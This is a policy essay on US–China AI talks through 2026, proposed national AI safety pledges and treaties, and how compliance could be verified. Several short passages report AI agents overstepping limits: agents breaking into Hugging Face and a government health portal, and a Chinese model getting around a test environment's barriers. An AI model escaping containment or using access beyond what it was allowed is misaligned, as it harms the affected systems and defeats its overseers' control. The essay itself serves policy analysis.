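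SB 53 is stricter than the Paris Agreement in one respect, because a company must do what its framework says, not merely try. But the company still writes the framework, and it can weaken its promises if it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change. The law would therefore not have prevented a revision like Anthropic's. Because it punishes companies for breaking their promises, it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

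Voluntary pledges can also acquire legal force without a new law. Wildeford explains that when courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. A developer that skipped tests its competitors routinely ran could be liable for the resulting harm. This gives companies a reason to keep common practices, but if the whole industry relaxes a safeguard, courts may apply a lower standard.

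### What governments would be likely to do

If governments behaved like the companies, many would join a scheme of national pledges. The Seoul and Chinese commitments together cover 34 companies, three of which signed both. Most of the Chinese companies joined through a body linked to their government, which suggests that Beijing could bring its developers into a national pledge. But companies could sign without doing much. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories failed to publish the framework they had promised and faced no formal penalty. Wide participation in a national scheme would be equally weak evidence of effort.

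The pledges would probably also look alike. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that published frameworks typically cover tests for severe risks, information security, safeguards on released models and accountability within the company. Governments could agree on such headings quickly, but the contents would be harder to compare. For example, the two 2024 texts both ask companies to set limits on risk, but only one tells them to stop if they reach those limits.

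There is strong evidence that companies have backed away from pledges to pause, but little evidence that they have done so with other promises. Four leading developers have weakened their pause pledges, and their explanations have included what competitors might do. Promises to test models and publish the results have held up better, perhaps because keeping them rarely makes a company fall behind its competitors. A government can impose the same pause on every developer in its country, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival. But it cannot do this to developers abroad, and if it promised to pause on its own, it would face the same argument that led Anthropic to change its policy.

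## US–China talks on AI from 2024 to November 2026

The American and Chinese governments have discussed the risks of AI since 2024, and Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 with the subject on the agenda. They agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But by late November neither government had publicly promised a specific safety measure by a set date, whereas both had made dated promises on climate in 2014.

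### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first official dialogue took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and achieved little. The usual explanation is that the two countries sent different kinds of delegates. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. Singer (2026) gives a similar account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* and adds that the Chinese side wanted the Americans to lift their export controls.

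The Chinese foreign ministry's list of participants, in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), suggests a smaller mismatch in expertise. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but he brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. The Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The American team may still have been more expert, since a list of agencies does not show how much each person knew about AI.

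The two sides also wanted different things from the meeting. The Americans came to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and suppression" and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and sending more engineers would not have settled either point.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru. Both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement reported by the Slovak newspaper Pravda (*O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*). The two leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this as a model for later understandings because neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

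The nuclear statement was parallel action, like the climate targets of 2014, but it required less of both governments. They confirmed a restraint that each already favored, with no way to check compliance, whereas the climate targets required changes that outsiders could measure.

### Why the talks resumed

Official talks on AI made little further progress until 2026. On 7 April of that year, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems. None of them was Chinese, and the company turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for restarting talks.

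Singer also argues that 2026 was a better time for talks than 2024 because Chinese institutions had begun to invest more in safety and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the test results resembled his company's findings. Chinese and American experts now had comparable evidence to discuss.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that he spoke of promoting AI as well as governing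 it.

The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side (National Business Daily, 2026). Both men were also responsible for the trade negotiations.

### One agreement, two names

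Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. When it ended on 25 September, the two governments announced they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in a few sentences. The White House published much the same terms but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and claimed both presidents had agreed to use that term.

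The Chinese foreign ministry kept the ordinary term, AI, but said it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Each government could therefore publish the agreement in the language it preferred, much as the English and Chinese texts of 2014 differed slightly on national circumstances. The difference does no harm while the agreement contains no duties, but it could matter later, because a rule for "super intelligence" might cover only a few of the most advanced models, while a rule for AI could cover ordinary software.

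The White House gave no starting date for the channel, as InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, pointed out. It also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash, and who would answer the call.

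The need for such a channel was clear by then. In July, almost 700 agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to work out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thought it was unclear how either government could reassure the other.

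Chinese negotiators appear to have wanted firm rules for the channel. In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to China's state broadcaster, described their aims in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"). A person involved on the Chinese side said time had been short in September, so the two countries planned to discuss specific questions in November. They included how to classify AI risks and define serious loss of control, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The article also called for more countries to have a say.

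### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming summit in Shenzhen, where Xi would host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity".

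Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The White House had not published its own account by the following day.

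Instead, Bessent described the result in a television interview on 20 November, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved. These are three different rules. Under the first, a person would have to take part in every decision, including each drone strike. Under the last, a commander might approve an operation once and leave the rest to machines.

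VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The ministry did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

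Chinese officials do sometimes make written statements on military AI. Elbalad News (2026) reported that later in November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. That statement sets no specific limits either, as far as the report shows. But another government could quote it to Beijing, which it could not easily do with Bessent's account of a private conversation.

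Trump's remarks did little to clarify the American position. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times story (Frudd, 2026), but at the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The officials' dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). It is unclear whether the officials met that day, and neither government appears to have published a result. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

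### Compared with 2014

| | Climate, November 2014 | AI, by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published text | One joint announcement | Two separate accounts of the September agreement; none of the reported military understanding |
| What the United States would do | Cut net emissions by 26–28% from the 2005 level | Hold talks and help set up an incident channel |
| What China would do | Stop the growth of its carbon dioxide emissions; get around 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources | The same |
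| Date | 2025 for the United States, around 2030 for China | November 2026 for the next talks; none for the channel |
| What outsiders could check | Emissions and energy statistics | Whether officials met |

The only dated promise on AI was to hold another meeting. The incident channel is more substantial, but it is a joint mechanism with no start date, and it does not require either country to make its models safer.

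The comparison is a little unfair to the AI talks. The 2014 climate negotiations were secret, so an observer in October 2014 would have seen even less progress on climate than was visible on AI in October 2026. Officials could likewise be discussing more about AI than they admit.

But the climate negotiators could draw on figures each government had already worked out at home. The AI negotiators have less to announce, though they do have some domestic measures to draw on. Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that set up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models, and Chinese companies have promised their industry alliance that they will test their models.

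The American side also has the same political weakness as in 2014. Obama went to Beijing a week after his party lost the midterm elections, and Trump arrived in Shenzhen about two weeks after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. A research economist told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver on his promises. A successor can also easily drop anything he agrees to on his own authority.

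### Whether the two sides should bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander think technical officials from both countries should meet regularly to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They do not want the dialogue to be a negotiation. Each government would decide for itself what to do, and neither would test its models or hold back a release only because the other had agreed to do so. They take this idea of "parallel" discussions and actions from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

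Their main reason is the lack of trust. If each safety measure is a concession, a government has a reason to withhold useful measures until it gets something in return. A measure that a government adopts for its own protection also survives if the talks collapse. China, for example, kept its climate targets through two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement.

Open models are the weak point. MacCarthy and Schonander propose discussing how to make them more secure, but not pressing China to release fewer of them. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. The American government also encourages open models. But anyone who downloads one can change it without the developer knowing and may be able to remove its safeguards. Both governments say they want to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, and open models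 are one of the easiest ways for those actors to get them. Exchanging test results would show how dangerous a model was but would not stop a developer from publishing it.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant whose views MacCarthy and Schonander describe, wants the governments to go further and agree on red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and their use by third parties. A "crisis management mechanism" would deal with violations and accidents. The argument for such an agreement is strongest where a failure to communicate could cause a war, because officials who receive a warning need to know what it means. If each government chose its own definition of an incident, they could easily miss each other's warnings.

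In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff. They could do most of this in parallel, since each country can write its own reporting law. Only the threshold and the procedure have to match, so the negotiation could be quite small.

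MacCarthy and Schonander object that red lines are premature and should come, if at all, only after the two sides have gradually built some trust. A hotline may also fail when it is most needed. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the American defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, as wanting agreements that would probably place "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The case for such agreements is that talking cannot protect one country from a reckless release in the other. If safety depends on whoever does the least to ensure it, the United States needs to change what Chinese developers do, and it is in a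 stronger position to ask for that while it is ahead.

It is less clear what China would get in return. McGuire wants tighter export controls and would keep them out of the safety talks, so the Americans could not offer access to chips. They could offer limits on their own models, but he proposes only modest ones. After the September summit, he acknowledged that its results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this would probably refuse limits that might keep it in second place.

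Chinese officials object to the whole American approach. In their view, a country cannot restrict another's access to computing power and then ask it to accept safety limits. Guo said in September that the dialogue rested on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" and that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. When asked on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed groups, as China News Service (2026) reported.

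The argument is persuasive because the American officials who talk about shared risks also talk about winning. When Bessent described the military understanding in an interview, he also called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Chinese experts who welcomed the 2024 Geneva talks had already said that Washington would have to give up technological protectionism if it wanted common solutions.

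Export controls are a poor reason to leave a model untested, however, because a dangerous Chinese model would threaten people in China first. A larger role for the UN would not solve the problem between the two countries that build the most capable systems, either. Some American critics suspect that Beijing favors long negotiations because they delay change.

American analysts mostly agree that chips should stay out of the safety talks. Singer rejects any deal that would exchange "chips for safety", as do MacCarthy and Schonander. But the governments have put the AI dialogue inside their trade consultations, where Bessent and He worked out tariff relief on $30 billion of goods in each direction. If the same two officials also lead the AI talks, it will be hard to keep AI and trade separate.

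### What experienced negotiators consider feasible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled 13 experts as a fellow at GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. The newsletter ChinaTalk published his findings before the September summit.

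They gave each of 12 possible topics two ratings from 1 to 5. One was for how likely official talks were to make meaningful progress on it, given the many ways such talks have failed before, and the other was for how much it mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The safety experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered them more urgent.

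Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel explains that the first three concern threats that harm both countries and that experts can discuss in technical terms. He suggests that a working group on one or two topics begin with exchanges of information that require little of either country, then move to closer cooperation.

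The former officials had reasons to be cautious. China suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries had worked well together on climate, and the dispute had nothing to do with it. The safety experts may know more about the dangers, but participants in unofficial talks do not have to get their governments to agree to a text.

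The poll is too small to rank the topics with much confidence, and Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals. All the experienced negotiators were American, so their views on what China would accept are useful but may differ from what Chinese officials would say.

### What announcing together would add

In the strictest version of parallel action, neither government's step depends on the other's. Each could announce its own step at any time, so the summit seems unnecessary.

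In 2014, the prospect of a joint announcement helped the Americans get China to publish an energy goal that had been internal. A similar negotiation on AI could lead a government to disclose testing rules or reporting requirements that it already has but has not shown to anyone abroad.

A joint announcement can also weaken the argument, often made by American companies and politicians, that caution would hand the lead to China. That argument would be harder to make about a particular safety test if Xi had publicly promised that Chinese developers would run it too. Kimmel makes the related point that officials can do practical work with the other country more safely once their president has endorsed it.

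The effect depends on how much the step slows development. Reporting accidents hardly slows it, so knowing that the rival is doing the same may be enough to overcome resistance. A long pause would still need a reciprocal deal that both governments could check, even if the two presidents called it something else.

Announcements can also take the place of action. Kimmel warns that both governments may want to talk without acting, because a new dialogue makes a difficult summit look productive and its host look responsible. The understanding on military AI gave Trump a result to bring home from Shenzhen without requiring Xi to publish anything about it.

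## What national AI safety pledges would contain and how they could be checked

Proposals for an "AI Paris Agreement" focus more on the form of the agreement than on what any one country would pledge. None includes the kind of dated promise that was missing from the US–China talks.

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio gives the longest list of what pledges would contain. She likes how the Paris Agreement combines voluntary commitments with regular updates and pressure from other countries, and would add the testing and verification found in nuclear treaties. Countries would share definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny and standards for evaluation. Companies would have to report incidents, protect model weights and submit risky systems to independent tests.

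Palacio's proposal includes a shared definition, which countries could not each choose for themselves, and reports that would be mandatory rather than voluntary. She also wants political bodies that can impose consequences on governments that ignore their commitments. The Paris Agreement has no such bodies. She does not say which duties each country would choose for itself, so her proposal looks more like a common rulebook with regular reviews than a set of self-chosen pledges.

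Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* deals more directly with self-chosen targets. It mentions their familiar weaknesses and adds that governments may hesitate to criticize another country's weak pledge for fear of drawing attention to their own. The article reports that most experts who compare AI with climate would copy the UN's climate science panel rather than its treaties. It doesn't suggest what a national pledge might contain.

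In *After Paris* (2025), Jared Perlo draws the opposite lesson from climate diplomacy. He wrote it a week after an AI summit in Paris whose declaration the United States and Britain refused to sign. He points out that governments needed 21 annual conferences to produce the Paris Agreement, which he calls "a meager pact". He wants them to start negotiating binding, enforceable rules on AI now, so that a text is ready when the danger becomes clearer. Perlo also blames Kyoto's negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would ratify. Negotiators of a binding AI treaty could make the same mistake.

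### Treaties with common limits

The more detailed agreements that researchers have proposed mostly give countries no choice over their central duties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the loosest was 10,000 times the strictest.

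Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let public AI safety institutes set a threshold above which models must be tested. The institutes would test these models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty could work only if both the United States and China joined.

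*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further. MIRI is an American organization that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless researchers first learn to control it. The draft agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses more than 10²². Inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also prohibit research into better training methods, since these could produce a more capable model within the same limit.

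The United States and China would lead the coalition and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues reject a system in which governments volunteer their chips for monitoring, because each government would assume the other was hiding some. Their limit would also stop developers in both countries from using as much computation to train a model as they have already used for some existing ones. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement and that governments do not yet want such an agreement. They therefore propose stages that start with transparency and confidence-building, which could include national pledges.

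In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that such a limit last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider built one.

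All three designs address the danger that one country's caution does little good while its rival takes risks. They also depend on governments being worried enough to accept common limits. Self-chosen pledges are for governments that are not yet that worried, or that do not trust each other enough to accept such limits.

### Two pledges, as an illustration

The 2014 Lima decision listed what countries might explain in their climate plans, including the starting point, the period, what the plan covered, the methods used and why the country considered it fair and ambitious. The table adapts these headings to two AI pledges, neither of which has been proposed by either government. The measures build on laws, drafts and institutions that exist in each country, but the dates, the Chinese reporting deadline and the way the measures are combined are invented.

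| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same, plus any model with at least 2 trillion parameters |
| Testing before release | Federal testers have each model for 30 days | The state's review before launch adds tests for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control |
| Outside audit | An external auditor checks yearly whether each company followed its safety framework | State-approved laboratories repeat the tests on a sample of models |
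| Incident reports | To a federal office within 15 days | To the internet regulator within three days |
| Security of weights | The auditor checks protection against theft | Developers of unpublished models meet a national standard |
| Open release | Developers first test the model with its safeguards removed | Developers need the same test before they get an export license |
| Date | Voluntary from July 2027; "best efforts" to pass a law by the end of 2028 | Binding rules by the end of 2028 |
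| Evidence offered | Agreements and laws; yearly list of models tested; audit summaries; number of incidents | Published standards; yearly list of models tested or refused; test summaries; number of incidents |
| Why fair and ambitious | The leading developers accept tests that no federal law requires | A review that mostly covers content now covers severe dangers, in a country with less computing power |

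The American date has two parts because the president cannot promise a law. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly says that this does not authorize mandatory licensing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would mandate a review by the National Security Agency. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

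Its prospects are unclear. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Trump can veto their bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Obama had the same difficulty with legislation in 2014, when the US and Chinese governments also used the phrase "best efforts".

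Congress could also weaken an American pledge that relied on state laws, such as those of California or New York. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would as introduced stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since circulated a summary under which stricter state laws would remain.

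China already reviews AI products before companies launch them. Samm Sacks, a Chinese technology policy specialist at the think tank New America, wrote in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan that these reviews mainly check whether models follow the country's content rules. But she also describes a September 2026 report, linked to the internet regulator, that calls for evaluations before deployment and warns of a catastrophic loss of control. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that on 3 November an official of China's planning agency said the agency was speeding up AI legislation and that developers must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. A Chinese pledge to check for dangerous capabilities in the existing reviews would be consistent with these proposals.

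The rule on open release would build on an export-control proposal of 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a license to export the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (weights), or ranks among the world's top ten on some measure. The commerce ministry plans simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licenses, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In the illustration, a developer would get an automatic license only after a safety test.

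California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to estimates that ChinaTalk cites, no released Chinese model was thought to have crossed it as of 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many operations. Four Chinese models had at least two trillion parameters. The Chinese pledge has a second threshold because the Californian one alone would have covered no Chinese model.

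### Comparing the pledges

A critic could object that nobody can tell which country promised more. Comparing the 2014 climate targets was hard, but analysts could convert both into tonnes of carbon dioxide using assumptions about economic growth. Safety work has no such unit. For example, thirty days of testing by people who can examine a model's inner workings may reveal more than three months of testing through a chat window.

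Simple counts can also mislead. If American testers examined nine of ten covered American models before release and Chinese testers examined all four covered Chinese models, China would have the higher percentage. How much that difference mattered would depend mainly on what the untested American model could do.

The best reply is to compare test results rather than the effort spent on testing. Many Chinese models are open, so both countries could run the same tests on the same model and check whether their results match. Outsiders have already tested one of the four large Chinese models. Researchers said that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If the two countries' results matched on open models, each would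 have more reason to believe the other's results for closed ones.

British and American testers have jointly examined closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so governments that trust each other can cooperate in this way. But the tests are not fully reliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a question can noticeably change a model's score, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Shared tests would therefore help each government judge whether the other was looking for the right dangers, but they would not provide a common scale for comparing the two pledges.

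### Promising what a government already does

A government choosing its own pledge has an obvious reason to list what it is already doing, and much of the illustration could be criticized for this. The leading American companies have agreed to external auditors, and the June order already provides for access before release. China has begun work on a state-led safety benchmark for AI models, although *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as the risks the benchmark would address.

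Reviewers could judge whether a pledge is new more easily in AI safety than in climate policy. They would only have to read the existing rules to see whether a testing duty is new, whereas analysts had to forecast 16 years of China's emissions to decide whether its 2030 peak was. Each government could start its pledge with a list of what the law required on the day it made the pledge.

By that standard, the illustrative Chinese pledge is newer than the American one. Its tests for dangerous capabilities would add to a review that now focuses on content. China's main guidance on AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, a national standards committee, includes an appendix on managing AI agents. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may lose control of the pace and direction. A pledge would set a deadline for following some of the framework's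 advice. At least until Congress passed a law, the American pledge would mostly extend voluntary arrangements to every covered model.

A law that only matches current practice still has some value, because it would stop companies from loosening their rules to match a domestic competitor. It would not bind foreign competitors, but a 30-day delay is small compared with the roughly seven-month American lead that Finke assumes.

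Deadlines can also encourage the behavior they are meant to prevent. ChinaTalk notes that the Chinese export rules would exempt technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules take effect. A pledge to test models from the end of 2028 could similarly lead developers to rush out untested models that autumn. To avoid this, governments could apply the testing requirement to any covered model that developers still update after the deadline.

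### What the other side could check

A country estimates most of its carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the amount of each fuel it burned by that fuel's carbon content. Outsiders can repeat the calculation from energy and trade statistics, as the Global Carbon Project does. If they overlook 1% of the coal, their figure for coal emissions is about 1% too low. Overlooking 1% of AI models could be a much more serious error, because the missing models could include the most dangerous one.

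| Promise | What outsiders could see | What it would confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To adopt a law or standard | The published text | That the rule exists, but not that officials enforce it |
| To test models before release | Published results; anyone can repeat many tests on open models | Most of it for open models, less for closed ones |
| To require outside audits | The auditor's name and a summary | That an audit took place; its quality depends on the auditor |
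| To report incidents | Notices, and disclosures by victims | That certain incidents happened, but not that the list is complete |
| To protect weights | An audit summary, or news of a theft | Very little |
| To limit or pause training | Large data centers, electricity use and chip sales | How much a country could train, but not what it is training |

Promises to pass laws and to test open models are the easiest to confirm. A foreign tester can download an open model and compare its behavior with the published results. For a closed American model, Chinese testers could at best send prompts to the finished product, and the company might not allow even that. China would reveal more about its models than the United States simply because of how its companies release them.

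Audits could make up for some of this, but the auditors would need access to trade secrets. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal that government testers with security clearances do the most sensitive work, and another that safety institutes recognize each other's results. Under the second, American officials would have to trust a laboratory that answers to Beijing, and Chinese officials would have to trust one that works with American intelligence agencies. American developers have promised to put independent monitors inside their companies, but CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that China has not proposed this.

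If a country reports no incidents, it is hard to tell whether its developers are careful or secretive. Attacks on foreign companies are easier to confirm, because the victim may notice and report them. But an accident inside a developer's own network could stay hidden for as long as the developer and its government wanted.

Data centers, by contrast, are large and use so much electricity that satellites and power records can reveal them. But a data center used to train a new model looks much the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions with an old model. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips to tell the difference.

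Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds of verification from most to least feasible: tracing chips through customs and financial records, remote sensing, inspections, and devices in the chips. A chip could carry an identifier that reveals its location, or software that detects when someone connects it to an unauthorized cluster. These devices need more research, and governments might have to refit or replace chips already in use.

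A pause or a limit on training would depend on the less feasible methods. But governments have accepted intrusive checks before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how American and Soviet negotiators agreed in the START I nuclear treaty to let inspectors stay at certain facilities around the clock and examine any vehicle or container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. Such access can end quickly, as it did in August 2022, when Russia stopped inspections under a successor treaty.

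The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining it, and the other parties learned of the program only when people who worked on it defected. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks partly because it could expose companies' secrets. American AI companies would raise the same objection to foreign inspectors, and with more reason, because a model's weights are the product and can be copied.

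For this reason, the illustrative pledges don't limit training. They require tests before release, which leaves a large gap because a developer can do harm with a model it never releases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used an unreleased OpenAI model. A government could extend its pledge to models that companies use only internally, but its rival would have little way of knowing whether those companies complied.

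### How often governments should renew them

Under the Paris Agreement, countries renew their plans every five years. On that schedule, the technical parts of an AI pledge would be out of date long before the next round. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations with 1/243 as many.

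The pledges would start to leave out capable models much sooner than that. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the estimated rate, in about a year and a half a run of that size would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today, without crossing the line. The Chinese pledge might still cover the model through its second line, but a developer can often stay under that line by using fewer parameters.

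The usual answer is to revise the threshold more often. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would do so at intervals ranging from a year to a couple of months. The rest of a pledge can change more slowly, because it takes years to pass a law, hire testers and accredit auditors, and companies would find it hard to follow a rule that changed every few months. Governments could keep a five-year pledge for their laws and institutions and let technical officials adjust the thresholds and the list of tests twice a year. Finke also proposes a five-year term, but his agreement would already restrict training while officials worked out what should come next.

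Frequent revision gives governments more opportunities to weaken their pledges, as AI companies have done when revising their frameworks. The pledges could allow a government to strengthen its commitments at any time but require notice before it weakened them. Finke's four months would also be a reasonable notice period, since it would give the other country time to react.

Late submissions are a constant problem under the Paris Agreement, but they would cause less trouble between two countries that could call each other directly. Elections would matter more, because a five-year American pledge made in 2027 would run for about three years under Trump's successor.

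### Where a common minimum is needed

Some duties work only if countries define them together. The clearest example is the incident notice that the two governments plan to exchange. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill Broadband Breakfast describes, would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but only those that happen outside structured testing and involve systems the company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased model. If Washington used this definition and a similar test went wrong in a Chinese network, the developer might not have to tell the US government, which would then have nothing to pass on to Beijing.

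A common definition would place little burden on either country. It would not slow down any developer, and neither country would have to say which of them was ahead. Either government could still ask its own companies to report more.

The second case is the release of open weights, which is a weakest-link problem. The common minimum would list dangerous abilities, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that still has them after someone removes its safeguards. The Chinese export proposal is already a partial step in this direction. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists AI with powerful attack capabilities, including the ability to escape test environments and copy itself, among the technologies that companies could not export at all.

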